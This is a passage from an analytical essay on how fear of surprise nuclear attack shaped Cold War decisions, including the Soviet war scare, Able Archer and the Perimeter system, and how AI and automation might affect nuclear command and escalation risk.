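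Schelling's own answer was more reassuring than people often assume, because in one of his games fear does not build up step by step between the two sides. In this game, from *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), each side values peace at 1, a successful surprise attack at 0.5, a simultaneous attack at 0 and being surprised at −0.5. Each side also has some chance of attacking through madness or error, and both sides know these chances. If both chances are below 50 percent, both sides hold back, and worrying about the other's worry does not change that. If either chance is above 50 percent, fear leads both to attack, even though they are rational and fully informed.

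Fear can build up between nervous people. Suppose a householder's chance of shooting is 2 percent plus half of a burglar's chance, and the burglar's depends on the householder's in the same way. Each then has a 4 percent chance of shooting. If each adds nine tenths of the other's chance instead of half, each has a 20 percent chance.

Schelling found that fallible warning systems can have the same effect on calm governments. Someone has to decide whether a shape on a radar screen is a bomber or a seagull. When an attack seems more likely, it makes sense to demand less evidence before responding, but that makes a false alarm more likely to start a war. The other side then has more reason to fear an attack and adjusts its own system.

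### Why leaders might still wait

The threshold formula makes pre-emption look more tempting than it usually is. A state with vulnerable missiles is often too weak to disarm its rival, so striking first would spare it little damage. If the rival has submarines at sea, *F* might be 150 instead of 80, and even with *S* at 160 the threshold would be 94 percent.

The formula also treats a war that leaders start as no worse than an equally destructive one that someone else starts. But leaders dread being responsible for a nuclear war, especially one that began with their own mistake. If this dread adds 60 to the original *F* of 80, the threshold is 88 percent.

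The formula's most important omission is that leaders can also put off the decision. In an hour they may learn that a warning was false, get a message to the other side or move some of their launchers out of danger. Schelling wanted the United States to have forces that could survive an attack, so that leaders could wait. In his magazine article *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, he asked for forces that "do not have to go off like a match in a fireworks factory". Ellsberg did not expect the formula to settle decisions, and described the framework as at most "a machine for asking useful questions".

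Leaders are much less willing to wait if they think they will have nothing left to fire in an hour. Whether they wait may then depend on how well they think the rival's technology works.

### Systems that only have to look capable

*How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) applies this reasoning to an AI system for tracking mobile missile launchers. It argues that such a system "needs only to be perceived as capable to be destabilizing", and that a nearly effective system might be more dangerous than one that works. A state that expects to lose its second-strike capability would be under pressure to strike first or build more weapons.

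Their report draws on three workshops that RAND held in 2017 for specialists in AI and nuclear security. Some participants, whom Geist and Lohn call Alarmists, made the argument about perception. Others thought that tracking launchers would be too hard for AI even in 2040. A third group pointed out that small changes to an AI system's inputs can fool it, so a country confident of fooling its rival's system might stop worrying about it. The rival might also trust its own system too much and attack as a result.

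Fear would be most likely to lead to an attack if a government thought it had only minutes to act. Launchers can move while a missile is on its way, so an attack from farther away has to cover a larger area. In a RAND model, covering one launcher took three large warheads from a submarine ten minutes away, but only one or two cruise missiles fired from close by. An attacker would therefore want its weapons near the launchers, and its opportunity would last only minutes. If such weapons appeared around a country's borders, its leaders might believe they had to use their missiles or lose them. Geist and Lohn suggest agreements to keep these weapons at a distance.

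Later writers have made similar arguments. Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, argues that a new capability should affect escalation only as far as it changes what states expect of each other in battle. Chyba's example also depends on perception, since the satellite swarm he describes frightens Moscow and Beijing even though decoys might defeat it. But these writers all reason from much the same theory of deterrence, so their agreement is not independent evidence for it.

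History supports the claim about weapons more clearly than the claim about striking first. The Soviet Union planned countermeasures to Reagan's missile defences although nobody had built the defences. Geist and Lohn's examples from Russia are also weapons, including the Poseidon drone and Sarmat, a heavy missile that Russia keeps in silos and might have to fire during an American attack. Relying on such a missile is dangerous because it leaves leaders less time to check a warning, but it is very different from deciding to attack.

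### Satellites and command links with two uses

A government may also become convinced that a nuclear attack is coming because of something its enemy did for another reason. Inadvertent escalation happens when one side unknowingly crosses a line. Johnson takes three main causes from the political scientist Barry Posen: the security dilemma, the confusion of war, and military plans that favour attack.

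Equipment that serves both nuclear and conventional forces makes such mistakes easier. American satellites that watch for nuclear missile launches also warn troops of attacks by shorter-range missiles, and some American communications satellites carry orders to both kinds of forces. China's DF-26 missile can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. In a conventional war, an enemy would have good military reasons to attack any of these. The country that lost them would also be less able to detect or respond to a nuclear attack, which is what it would expect to happen just before one.

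Losing warning satellites in a conventional war is more alarming if the victim thinks conventional attackers rarely target them. Suppose a government sees a 5 percent chance that its enemy is preparing a nuclear strike, and believes that an enemy planning one would blind its warning satellites 90 percent of the time. The enemy then blinds them. If the government thinks that an enemy fighting only a conventional war would do this 30 percent of the time, its estimate of the chance of a nuclear strike should rise to about 14 percent. If it thinks the figure is only 5 percent, its estimate should rise to about 49 percent. In either case, it has also lost the satellites that could have shown that no missiles were coming.

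In May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged a ballistic missile warning radar at Armavir, in southern Russia. Russia did not treat this as the start of a nuclear attack. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so the episode is weak evidence of what would happen if the United States or China disabled the other's warning sensors.

### The Soviet war scare

In the early 1980s, some Soviet leaders appear to have feared that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. The fullest American account is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. It draws on hundreds of documents and more than 75 interviews with American and British officials. The government kept it top secret until 2015, and parts are still censored.

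In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, who headed the KGB, the Soviet security and foreign intelligence service, told a KGB conference that the new Reagan administration was preparing for war and might strike first. The KGB and Soviet military intelligence made watching for an attack their top priority. The programme became known as RYaN, from the Russian words for nuclear missile attack.

The KGB gave its officers some predictable instructions, such as to look for NATO's war plans, find the airfields that President Reagan's airborne headquarters would use, and cultivate fairly senior State Department officials who might talk. It also told them to track money and gold on Wall Street, along with fine jewellery and collections of rare paintings. Its London office had to watch banks, slaughterhouses and post offices, and report campaigns for blood donors. From February 1983 the office had to send a report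 every two weeks, even if it had nothing new. Moscow told the office that seven to ten days would pass between NATO's preliminary decision to attack and the attack itself.

Collecting blood and moving gold are useful warning signs of a nuclear attack only if they are more common before an attack than at other times. A government expecting a nuclear war might well do both, but people hold blood drives all the time.

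The KGB officers in London who worked on RYaN did not believe an attack was imminent, but they sent Moscow what it asked for. In March 1984 the office took a story about a cruise missile exercise from a British newspaper and sent it as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance". Moscow praised a report on a local blood drive as especially interesting. Because the reports usually lacked sources and context, they seemed to confirm what headquarters already feared, which increased the leaders' alarm and led to more reports.

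According to the board, the KGB also had a computer model, in use from 1979, that compared Soviet and American power. It contained 40,000 weighted items of military, economic and political data, reportedly chosen because Soviet experts thought such factors had been decisive in the Second World War. About 200 employees kept it up to date, and the Politburo, the Soviet Union's top decision-making body, reportedly received the results every month.

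The model set American power at 100 and expressed Soviet power as a share of it.

| Soviet score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The model's reading in 1984 |
| 40 | The critical threshold |

If the model's figure fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. A partly censored passage mentions a Soviet pre-emptive attack within weeks of that point. But the board found no sign that the model was tied to military plans, and did not know how much the Politburo relied on it. The board suspected that the model appealed to Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers.

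The model could not show whether the United States intended to attack. The KGB assumed that an American government with a decisive advantage might attack, so a weak Soviet economy could make war seem more likely even if American intentions had not changed.

Soviet planners had reason to worry that their forces were vulnerable to a surprise attack. No bombers were on alert, and usually fewer than a fifth of the missile submarines were at sea. The board believed that after such an attack the Soviet Union could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads that its military objectives required. But that was still about 1,500 warheads, and no sane American president would have accepted such a retaliation.

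### Pershing II

Soviet leaders were especially worried about Pershing II, an accurate American ballistic missile that NATO planned to put in West Germany from late 1983, along with cruise missiles. NATO was responding to new Soviet missiles aimed at Western Europe. The plan included 108 Pershing IIs, far too few to destroy the Soviet arsenal, but very few Soviet political leaders could authorise the use of nuclear weapons (the board thought no more than three). If an attack on Moscow killed those leaders, there might be nobody left who could order a launch.

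New radars and satellites had recently raised the Soviet Union's warning time for a submarine missile attack on Moscow to a little over 15 minutes. The Soviets calculated that Pershing II would cut this to about eight minutes, assuming that the missile could fly 2,500 kilometres. Its actual range was 1,800 kilometres, too short to reach Moscow from West Germany.

The fear was therefore exaggerated on the most important point, but it had some basis. The missile worked, and other Soviet command posts were within reach. In 1985 the Soviet Union moved a reserve headquarters for its missile forces from Smolensk to Orenburg, much further east. Soviet analysts may also have found it hard to trust an American figure for the range, since a slightly longer range would have made the threat much more serious.

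By then the Soviet armed forces had begun to prepare for a surprise attack on their country. Before 1980, missile submarines on duty had to be able to fire within four hours of an order. By the mid-1980s they could do so within 20 minutes. In January 1983 the military added an alert condition for a surprise attack already in progress.

### Able Archer

American-Soviet relations were very bad by the autumn of 1983. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. Later that month the Soviet warning system gave a false alarm of an American missile attack. In October the United States invaded Grenada, a Caribbean island with a communist government.

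From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer, a yearly exercise in which headquarters staff practised releasing nuclear weapons. In the scenario, Soviet troops had invaded West Germany using chemical weapons, and NATO responded with nuclear strikes. That year's exercise used new procedures for sending release orders and simulated moving NATO forces through several stages of alert. Some American aircraft also taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads.

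Soviet officers had particular reason to distrust NATO exercises. Their war plans assumed that NATO would attack under cover of one, and the Soviet Union had used exercises to prepare its own invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968.

On 8 or 9 November Moscow asked KGB offices in Western Europe to report on American bases and look for signs of an attack. Soviet aircraft flew more than 36 intelligence missions, significantly more than during earlier Able Archers. According to the board, the Soviet air force also suspended almost all its other flights from 4 to 10 November, probably to have as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. Helicopters took nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them, and some aircraft stood ready to take off within 30 minutes. The alert apparently ended by 11 November.

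American intelligence saw no large-scale mobilisation of the kind it expected before a Soviet attack on NATO. But Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, saw that Soviet aircraft were on alert and recommended against raising American readiness in response. This was probably wise. If frightened Soviet officers had seen American bombers preparing for combat during a simulated nuclear attack, they would have had much stronger evidence that the attack was real.

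### How close it came to war

In May 1984 the American intelligence agencies told the president that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict. Fritz Ermarth, who wrote the estimate, later described the Soviets as "just rattling their pots and pans". In 1990 the board disagreed. It thought that some Soviet leaders had been truly afraid, and that the United States might have unknowingly put relations "on a hair trigger", but it wrote that the depth of Soviet concern about Able Archer itself was hard to gauge.

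Others have gone further. *America's greatest intelligence failure?*, an essay in The Strategist, describes the world as having stood on "the edge of the nuclear abyss". The National Security Archive (2015), a research institute that spent 12 years getting the board's report released, presents the report as proof that the scare was real. In an earlier document collection, the Archive suggested that Soviet leaders were both posturing and afraid.

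*The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles 2020) uses records from former Warsaw Pact countries to argue that the Able Archer exercise did not nearly cause a war. It says that the Pact watched the exercise calmly and that RYaN was a research project that was nowhere near operational. Much of the war-scare story rests on Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain. Gordievsky published or inspired four versions of the story and smuggled out documents about RYaN, but none of those documents connects RYaN with Able Archer.

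Miles also finds that Soviet officials' memoirs treat the downing of the Korean airliner as the most dangerous moment of those years and do not mention the exercise. In July 1981 Andropov told the head of East Germany's secret police that the United States was preparing for war but "not willing to start a war". The historians who have used Eastern European archives most are also the most sceptical that war was close.

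This is strong evidence against the most dramatic version, but it leaves some things unexplained. Andropov made the remark more than two years before Able Archer, and only weeks after warning the KGB of a possible first strike. The KGB's archives remain closed. American intelligence separately detected the alert of Soviet aircraft, so the evidence for it does not depend on Gordievsky's word.

Some of the claims about RYaN can also be reconciled, since the KGB could order its officers to watch blood banks long before it had a working system for turning their reports into a warning. The claims about the computer model are harder to reconcile. The board says the model was in use by 1979, based on sources whose names are still secret.

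The evidence suggests that the Soviet Union genuinely feared an attack for several years, and that this fear changed how its forces trained and how quickly they could fire. It does not show that Soviet leaders came close to ordering a strike in November 1983. Moving weapons to aircraft would have helped the Soviet Union retaliate as well as attack first, and it moved many of them secretly, perhaps to avoid provoking the attack it feared. The largest Soviet rehearsals for nuclear war came the following spring, when there was no NATO exercise that could explain them.

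The fear faded during 1984, partly because the attack Moscow had expected for more than two years never came. The two leaders most closely associated with the fear also died that year, Andropov in February and Defence Minister Dmitry Ustinov in December. When the acting head of the KGB's London office raised RYaN with a senior friend in Moscow in January 1985, the friend replied with a strong Russian expletive.

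### Caution in past crises

Leaders who feared attack have sometimes chosen restraint, which is some of the best evidence against the idea that fear leads to pre-emption. In October 1962 the Soviet Union had a few dozen ICBMs and the United States had several times as many, so Soviet leaders had good reason to fear a disarming strike. Khrushchev withdrew the Soviet nuclear missiles from Cuba rather than strike first. President Kennedy had chosen a naval blockade over the air strike some advisers wanted, and he did not retaliate when a Soviet missile shot down an American U-2 over the island. The next year the two governments set up a direct communications link.

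Reagan also became more cautious. A week after Able Archer, he wrote in a diary entry quoted by Miles that Soviet leaders seemed terrified of an attack and that Washington should assure them it was not planning one. When he received later reports of Soviet alarm, he wondered whether the Soviets were afraid of the United States and said he wanted to discuss it with them face to face, according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2013). On the Soviet side, Andropov had warned the American diplomat Averell Harriman in June 1983 that war might come through miscalculation, a danger he called a common enemy.

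These cases suggest that leaders would need far stronger reasons to strike than a simple comparison of damage implies. Khrushchev had the most to fear from waiting but still waited, perhaps because he had too few missiles to gain anything by firing them. No frightened leader has yet struck first, and any theory that predicts they will has to account for this.

The record is short, however. If every serious crisis carried a 5 percent chance of nuclear war, the world would still have a 60 percent chance of getting through ten of them safely. Leaders also did not fully control events. During the Cuban crisis, American ships harassed a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo.

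Leaders also need time and good health to act cautiously. During Able Archer, Andropov, by then the Soviet leader, was gravely ill with kidney disease. Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the general staff, had publicly questioned whether ageing political leaders could make nuclear decisions in time, and the board thought he might have been hinting that the military should have authority to launch without them. The Soviet Union was already developing Perimeter, a system meant to make retaliation possible even if the country's leaders were dead.

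## How fear of sudden attack leads states to delegate decisions to machines

Perimeter was one response to the fear of a surprise attack. *Deterring or Spiralling* (Ellison, Sweijs and Ghirotto, 2025) lists five ways to protect the ability to retaliate. A state can build more weapons than an enemy could destroy, hide them, keep them moving or harden their silos. It can also delegate, which means loosening control over who or what may fire the weapons. Delegation is cheaper and quicker than building submarines, so it may appeal to a government that thinks it could soon be attacked.

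Letting a machine decide when to launch also adds a risk of accidental launch, even when the enemy isn't planning an attack. Suppose an automatic system would halve the yearly chance of a disarming attack but add a 0.1 percent chance a year of launching by mistake. Leaders who put the chance of attack at 1 percent a year would expect the system to cut the total risk of nuclear war to 0.6 percent. If the true chance of attack is only 0.1 percent, the system raises the total risk from 0.1 to 0.15 percent.

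### Launch on warning

A government that launches on warning fires its missiles before the enemy's warheads can destroy them in their silos or kill the leaders who give the order. But those leaders have only minutes to decide, the warning may be wrong, and they cannot call a ballistic missile back. A government that launches under attack waits for the first warheads to explode and fires before the rest arrive. The slowest option is to ride out the whole attack and retaliate with whatever survives.

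Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995) interviewed former Soviet officers and weapons designers for the Pentagon study *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*. General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, told them that satellites detected American missiles about 30 minutes before impact and that radar confirmed the attack about 14 minutes before. An order took 13 seconds to reach the launch sites, and the missiles needed 60 seconds to get ready. If leaders had taken ten minutes to decide after radar confirmation, they would have had less than three minutes to spare. Soviet planners thought a Pershing II could reach Moscow in about eight minutes, and in that case a ten-minute decision would have come too late.

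Experts disagree about whether the Soviet Union planned to fire on warning. Bruce Blair (2014), an American specialist in nuclear command, writes that it followed the United States in adopting this "accident-prone" policy. But Gennady Khromov, who had worked for the Soviet Military Industrial Commission since the 1960s, told Podvig that the Soviet Union would have waited for nuclear explosions on its territory before firing. Podvig's Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2019) explains that the Soviet Union, unlike the United States, had no warning radars far from its borders, so its leaders could not count on having time to decide before the first warheads landed.

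Translation accounts for some of the disagreement. Soviet officers spoke of a "retaliatory-meeting strike", which Western writers often take to mean launch on warning. Khromov used the term for launch under attack, but Korobushin used it for a launch based on satellite and radar data, so they seem to have disagreed about the plan as well. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, accepts that the system technically allowed launch on warning but considers it an extremely risky option that Soviet leaders did not need.

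Russia's 2020 nuclear doctrine reserves the right to use nuclear weapons if there is "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are on their way. A 2024 revision extends this to massive launches of other air and space weapons. Podvig suspects Russia may have published these passages partly to keep an attacker uncertain, since short warning is still a problem.

### Authority given in advance

Delegating launch authority in advance, known as pre-delegation, spares leaders a rushed decision. Blair, citing documents that the journalist Eric Schlosser obtained, writes that successive American presidents gave generals and admirals conditional authority to launch nuclear weapons. According to *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair 1993), the conditions include loss of contact with national leaders and signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Such arrangements existed from the 1950s until at least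 the mid-1980s.

American fear of a sudden attack had some basis. Secret American studies concluded that a small number of Soviet weapons could kill the political and military leaders of the United States and destroy their means of sending orders. If the Americans exaggerated anything, it was the chance that the Soviet Union would attempt such an attack.

The risk of pre-delegation grows with the number of people who have the authority. If 20 commanders each have a 0.1 percent chance of wrongly concluding in a crisis that Washington has been destroyed, the chance that at least one of them will is about 2 percent. A single broken communications link might also cut off all of them and lead them to make the same mistake.

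Soviet leaders refused to spread authority in this way, which Blair attributes to a political culture of control from the top. Instead, they dug deep command bunkers and built Perimeter.

### How Perimeter works

Blair's account of Perimeter comes from interviews with Russians who designed and operated it, and American officials confirmed important details. Podvig relies on Soviet documents and on people who worked on nuclear command. Blair and Podvig agree on much of the sequence.

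| Stage | Where humans come in | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| During a crisis or an alarm, a "preliminary command" makes a launch physically possible and gives a reserve command post conditional authority | Top political and military leaders approve it | Good, though it is unclear exactly who had to agree |
| The reserve post checks for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and for loss of contact with the leaders and the General Staff | A small crew works with automatic sensors | Good |
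| The post orders the launch of command rockets | Either an officer decides or the equipment does it automatically | Disputed |
| The rockets fly over the missile fields and broadcast launch orders | None | Good, from a test in 1984 |
| The missiles fire | None needed, since the order bypasses local crews | Good, from the same test |

In the test, on 13 November 1984, officers in a simulated war room in Leningrad sent a message to a radio station in the Moscow military district. The station passed a launch order to a command rocket at Kapustin Yar, in southern Russia. The rocket flew within radio range of a long-range missile in Kazakhstan and transmitted the order. The missile then took off towards a test area in Kamchatka, in the Russian Far East. American intelligence tracked the two launches, 40 minutes apart, and at first saw nothing unusual.

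The test showed that the rockets could launch distant missiles, but it did not show whether the decision to send the order was automatic. According to Blair, the radio station needed only a small team to carry out "certain mechanical procedures", and automatic equipment did the rest. Korobushin went further in December 1992. He told Hines and colleagues that a combination of light, radioactivity and pressure would trigger the system and that nobody would have to push a button. When asked whether an earthquake could set it off, he said the system was switched off and was only for use in a crisis.

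Viktor Surikov, whose team had designed the sensors, gave Hines and colleagues a different account nine months later, saying that Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, had rejected the automatic trigger and that nobody ever built it. Akhromeyev had acted on the advice of Korobushin himself, a trusted general. A third witness, General Andrian Danilevich, recalled that the military had considered automatic systems too dangerous and unreliable and stopped developing them. Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, note that several others interviewed for the same study said the trigger had been deployed.

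A document from 1985 supports Surikov and Danilevich. In it, Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Communist Party's department for military industry, complained that a proposal for a "fully automated retaliatory strike system" was not getting enough attention. Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006) quotes the complaint and concludes that the Soviet Union never built such a system. Belyakov is unlikely to have complained if one had already been working in 1984. The document does not rule out a system built later, but Podvig finds that the command system never operated in a fully automated mode.

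The evidence suggests that a person would still have had to decide whether to launch. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, summarising a 2009 report in Wired magazine, describes one man in a hidden bunker with a launch button. It is unknown how free that officer would have been to refuse. If he saw that every condition had been met, and his orders were to launch, he might not have been much of a safeguard.

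Perimeter may also have made war less likely. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes the Wired report, in which two Russians familiar with the system, Yarynich and Zheleznyakov, said that it was meant to restrain the Soviet Union's own leaders. A leader who knows that retaliation is certain can wait to see whether an alarm is false. This account suits the system's defenders, but it fits the procedure Podvig describes, in which leaders could respond to an alarm by giving only the preliminary command, leaving the irreversible decision until warheads had exploded. It would also explain why the system was kept secret, which makes little sense if the purpose was to deter the United States.

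Perimeter's safety depended on its conditions being unlikely to occur together by accident. If false signs of an explosion and a false loss of contact each had a one in 1,000 chance of occurring during a crisis, and were independent, the chance of both would be one in a million. But a single event could meet both conditions, such as a nuclear weapon exploding by accident near Moscow, which might set off the sensors and cut off contact with the leaders.

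### Which states would automate

Modern AI could take on more of this work than Soviet engineers could automate. Horowitz (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that a government's willingness to take dangerous risks with AI will depend mainly on its confidence in its second-strike capability. AI offers speed, and uncrewed submarines or bombers could stay on patrol much longer than crewed ones. But AI may fail in situations unlike those it was trained on, and no government has data from real nuclear attacks to train it with. A government that trusts its submarines to survive an attack has little reason to accept these risks for the sake of speed and longer patrols.

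Horowitz therefore expects the United States to keep relying on people for early warning and retaliation. Senior American officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI in these roles, and the Air Force rejected an uncrewed version of its new B-21 nuclear bomber. He expects Russia to be more interested in automation, because it considers its conventional forces weaker than America's and may have to rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. Russia's Poseidon drone and its talk of uncrewed nuclear bombers fit this prediction. Horowitz expects North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to be even more tempted to automate, because they see their nuclear forces as highly vulnerable.

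In 2022, North Korea moved toward such delegation, at least on paper, by adopting a law that calls for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers its nuclear command. The law does not specify that a machine would launch the strike, so it could equally describe giving officers launch authority in advance.

Russia fits the hypothesis poorly, since it has one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals and could almost certainly retaliate after any attack. Horowitz explains Russia's interest in delegating decisions to machines by adding a second factor, how much a country relies on nuclear weapons. That is reasonable, but each added factor makes the hypothesis harder to refute.

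Horowitz calls the hypothesis an empirical question for the years ahead. It would count against the hypothesis if the United States automated launch decisions while still trusting its submarines to survive an attack, or if North Korea and Pakistan grew more afraid of losing their weapons and still left every decision to humans. To test it fairly, researchers would have to measure a government's confidence in its weapons' survival before looking at what it automates. Otherwise they could explain any automation afterwards by saying the government must have been afraid.

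A government's confidence in its ability to retaliate is hard to measure because it depends on how much retaliation the government thinks it needs. According to Podvig, one Soviet document assumed that only about 15 percent of mobile launchers would survive an attack, and that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. That force could reassure a planner who wanted to hit 80 targets, but not one who wanted to hit thousands.

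A government may be confident that its weapons would survive an attack and still delegate because it doubts that anyone will be left to give the order. The United States had missile submarines at sea from 1960 but still gave commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons, because its leaders and communications remained vulnerable.

Horowitz also expects dictators to find AI attractive because they distrust their own soldiers, and a machine will not refuse an order. North Korea is both a dictatorship and vulnerable to foreign attack, so we cannot tell from its behavior which factor matters more. China would be a better test because its arsenal is growing and becoming harder to destroy. Its leaders should become less tempted to automate if the second-strike hypothesis is right, but they would still want control.

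### Wargames on vulnerable nuclear command

No government publishes how it would respond to a threat to its nuclear command, so researchers have used wargames to study this. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports on a crisis wargame with 580 players. Depending on the version, a team learned that its own nuclear command was vulnerable to cyberattack, that it could hack its rival's, both, or neither. Schneider told The Record that in her games, four to six people usually take roles such as head of state and finance minister and argue about what to do.

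Schneider and colleagues used games to test three hypotheses: that uncertainty about a technology might lead players to strike first, that it might make them hold back, and that certainty about a technology might encourage aggressive counterforce attacks. They found that fear of cyber vulnerabilities created no immediate incentive for pre-emptive nuclear use. The greater danger came from teams that were overconfident about their ability to hack the rival and planned more aggressive counterforce campaigns. A secondary finding was that vulnerable teams tended towards pre-delegation or automation.

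This supports the idea that frightened leaders are more likely to loosen control over their weapons than to fire them at once. But each team produces one set of decisions, so if the teams were the usual size, the 580 players produced only about 100 to 145 results. The players also didn't have to live with an automated system after the game. They could delegate authority on paper in a few seconds, whereas a real government would have to build the system and persuade its generals to accept it.

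In a later article, Schneider (2026) argues that the danger depends on how a country arranges its command network. A network that sends everything through a few central points is efficient but can create incentives for deliberate escalation. Complex networks that mix nuclear and conventional functions make inadvertent escalation and accidents more likely. Adding automatic backups to a vulnerable network could therefore reduce one danger while increasing another.

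### Threats that a machine would carry out

A government might also automate its weapons to frighten others. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, start from a familiar weakness of nuclear threats. If Russia invaded a NATO country and threatened to use nuclear weapons against anyone who helped defend that country, NATO governments might assume that the Russian president would back down, because carrying out the threat would invite retaliation. If Russia had handed the decision to a machine, its president's reluctance would matter less. The classic comparison is with a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and one throws the steering wheel out of the window so that the other can see he is unable to swerve.

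Suppose a NATO member thinks that suffering a nuclear attack would be 100 times as bad as abandoning an ally. It should help the ally if it puts the chance of attack below 1 percent. It will help if it believes a human leader has a 0.5 percent chance of carrying out the threat of nuclear attack, but stay out if it believes a machine has a 5 percent chance of doing so.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea in three survey experiments, one on British members of parliament and two on samples of the British public. They registered their predictions in advance. Respondents read about a future in which Russia invaded Estonia, then threatened Britain and other NATO countries with nuclear attack if they intervened. Some read that an automated system would carry out the threat, and others read that carrying it out would depend on human decisions. All three experiments provided at least some evidence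 that automated threats were more credible or made people more willing to back down, but the results were inconsistent.

The respondents learned from the survey that Russia had automated its threat. A real Russian government would have to convince NATO that the machine was on and that nobody could switch it off at the last moment, which is much harder to demonstrate than throwing away a steering wheel in a game of chicken. The government might not need a working machine. If enough people in NATO countries believed it had one, the bluff would have the same effect, as Khrushchev's imaginary missiles did for a while.

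The experiments also complicate Horowitz's hypothesis that fear for its second-strike capability might lead a state to automate. A confident state that wanted to seize territory might also do so. Schwartz and Horowitz regard Perimeter as basically defensive, because it was meant for use after an American attack. By contrast, a machine that threatened to fire if NATO troops crossed a border could start a nuclear war after a mistake as small as misreading a map.

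### Whether fears of automation are exaggerated

Ellison and colleagues complain that discussion of new technology and nuclear weapons is often "both alarmist and unspecific", with talk of machines launching weapons as in the Terminator films. Horowitz sets out the case that the danger is smaller than many people think. Armed forces want weapons that work and that they control, especially nuclear ones. Leaders dislike limiting their own choices. The American military is already struggling to adopt AI, in large part because it is hard to prove that AI is reliable, and governments have less reason to trust it with weapons that could destroy a country.

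AI might make a crisis safer. Software that recognised a launch sooner could give leaders more time to think, and tired or frightened people make mistakes too. By Korobushin's figures, leaders who took ten minutes to decide would have had less than three minutes left, and confirming the attack two minutes earlier would have given them nearly five.

Surikov's and Danilevich's testimony about Perimeter supports this case, since Soviet generals who feared an American first strike still rejected an automatic trigger. But it shows that weapons designers developed one and that a senior party official pushed for it. In a worse crisis, or under a different chief of staff, the generals might have accepted it.

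Two Americans, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, have argued in War on the Rocks, an online security magazine, that the United States needs its own automated "dead hand". Their original 2019 article relied partly on the claim that faster and stealthier missiles, including hypersonic ones, would leave a president too little time to respond. But missiles from a nearby submarine already leave less time than a glider fired from another continent would. The proposal shows how an exaggerated threat could lead a state to hand control of its response to a machine.

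Militaries also don't always get the working systems they want. Horowitz expects the danger to be greatest when governments are enthusiastic enough about AI to deploy it while it still has serious reliability problems. People then tend to trust it too much, which is called automation bias. After accidents, they may trust it too little and reject software that could have exposed a false alarm. Experience should eventually bring trust into line with performance, but nuclear attacks are too rare to provide much of it.

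A government could also lose control without deciding to automate a launch. If AI speeds up conventional war, leaders may fear losing their nuclear forces before they have time to consider using them. They might respond with launch on warning or pre-delegation. Both leave a human in charge but give that person less time or less information. Either policy seems more likely than a fully automatic launch system, because it requires only a change of orders.

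### Promises of human control

*Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, June 2026) reported that AI in nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Some work continued, such as protecting nuclear command networks against hackers, but the department was concentrating on intelligence analysis, planning and office work. It had already used AI to support military operations in Iran.

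Four of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly promised some form of human control over nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France did so in a joint paper for a 2022 conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In its nuclear review that year, the United States also promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp call this modest progress and a valuable first step.

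Russia has made no such promise, and neither, as far as is publicly known, have India, Israel, North Korea or Pakistan. These five include the three states that Horowitz considers most likely to be tempted.

The existing promises also do not stop a president from giving officers authority in advance or relying on AI to decide whether an attack is under way. A human who has three minutes to approve a machine's recommendation may satisfy the wording without exercising much control. Other states cannot easily check compliance either, because outsiders cannot see how much a weapon or warning system depends on software.

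In 2025 an international panel, the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain, proposed legally binding limits on AI in nuclear command. Horowitz suggests starting with less formal steps, such as a shared rule that humans must decide on any launch. Another such step would be an agreement to exchange information about accidents with autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 American-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. A government that fears losing its leaders in a first strike may refuse to join such agreements, since an automatic response could look like its best protection. It might give up that response more readily if its forces and communications were better able to survive an attack than if it were offered a treaty, but its rivals would have to accept that they could not disarm it.

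## When machines supply the false threat

People who keep control of nuclear weapons still depend on machines to detect an attack. Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, the screens at a Soviet warning centre south of Moscow showed one incoming American missile, then four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he knew that the satellite system was new. He correctly reported a malfunction to his superiors. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds.

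Horowitz's view that nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the machine is probably too strong. Soviet ground radars would have detected no missiles about a quarter of an hour later, and the leaders might have waited for nuclear explosions before firing. But former Soviet officials disagree about whether the leaders would have waited, and the alarm came less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down the Korean airliner, when Soviet leaders already feared an attack.

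### Why most alarms are false

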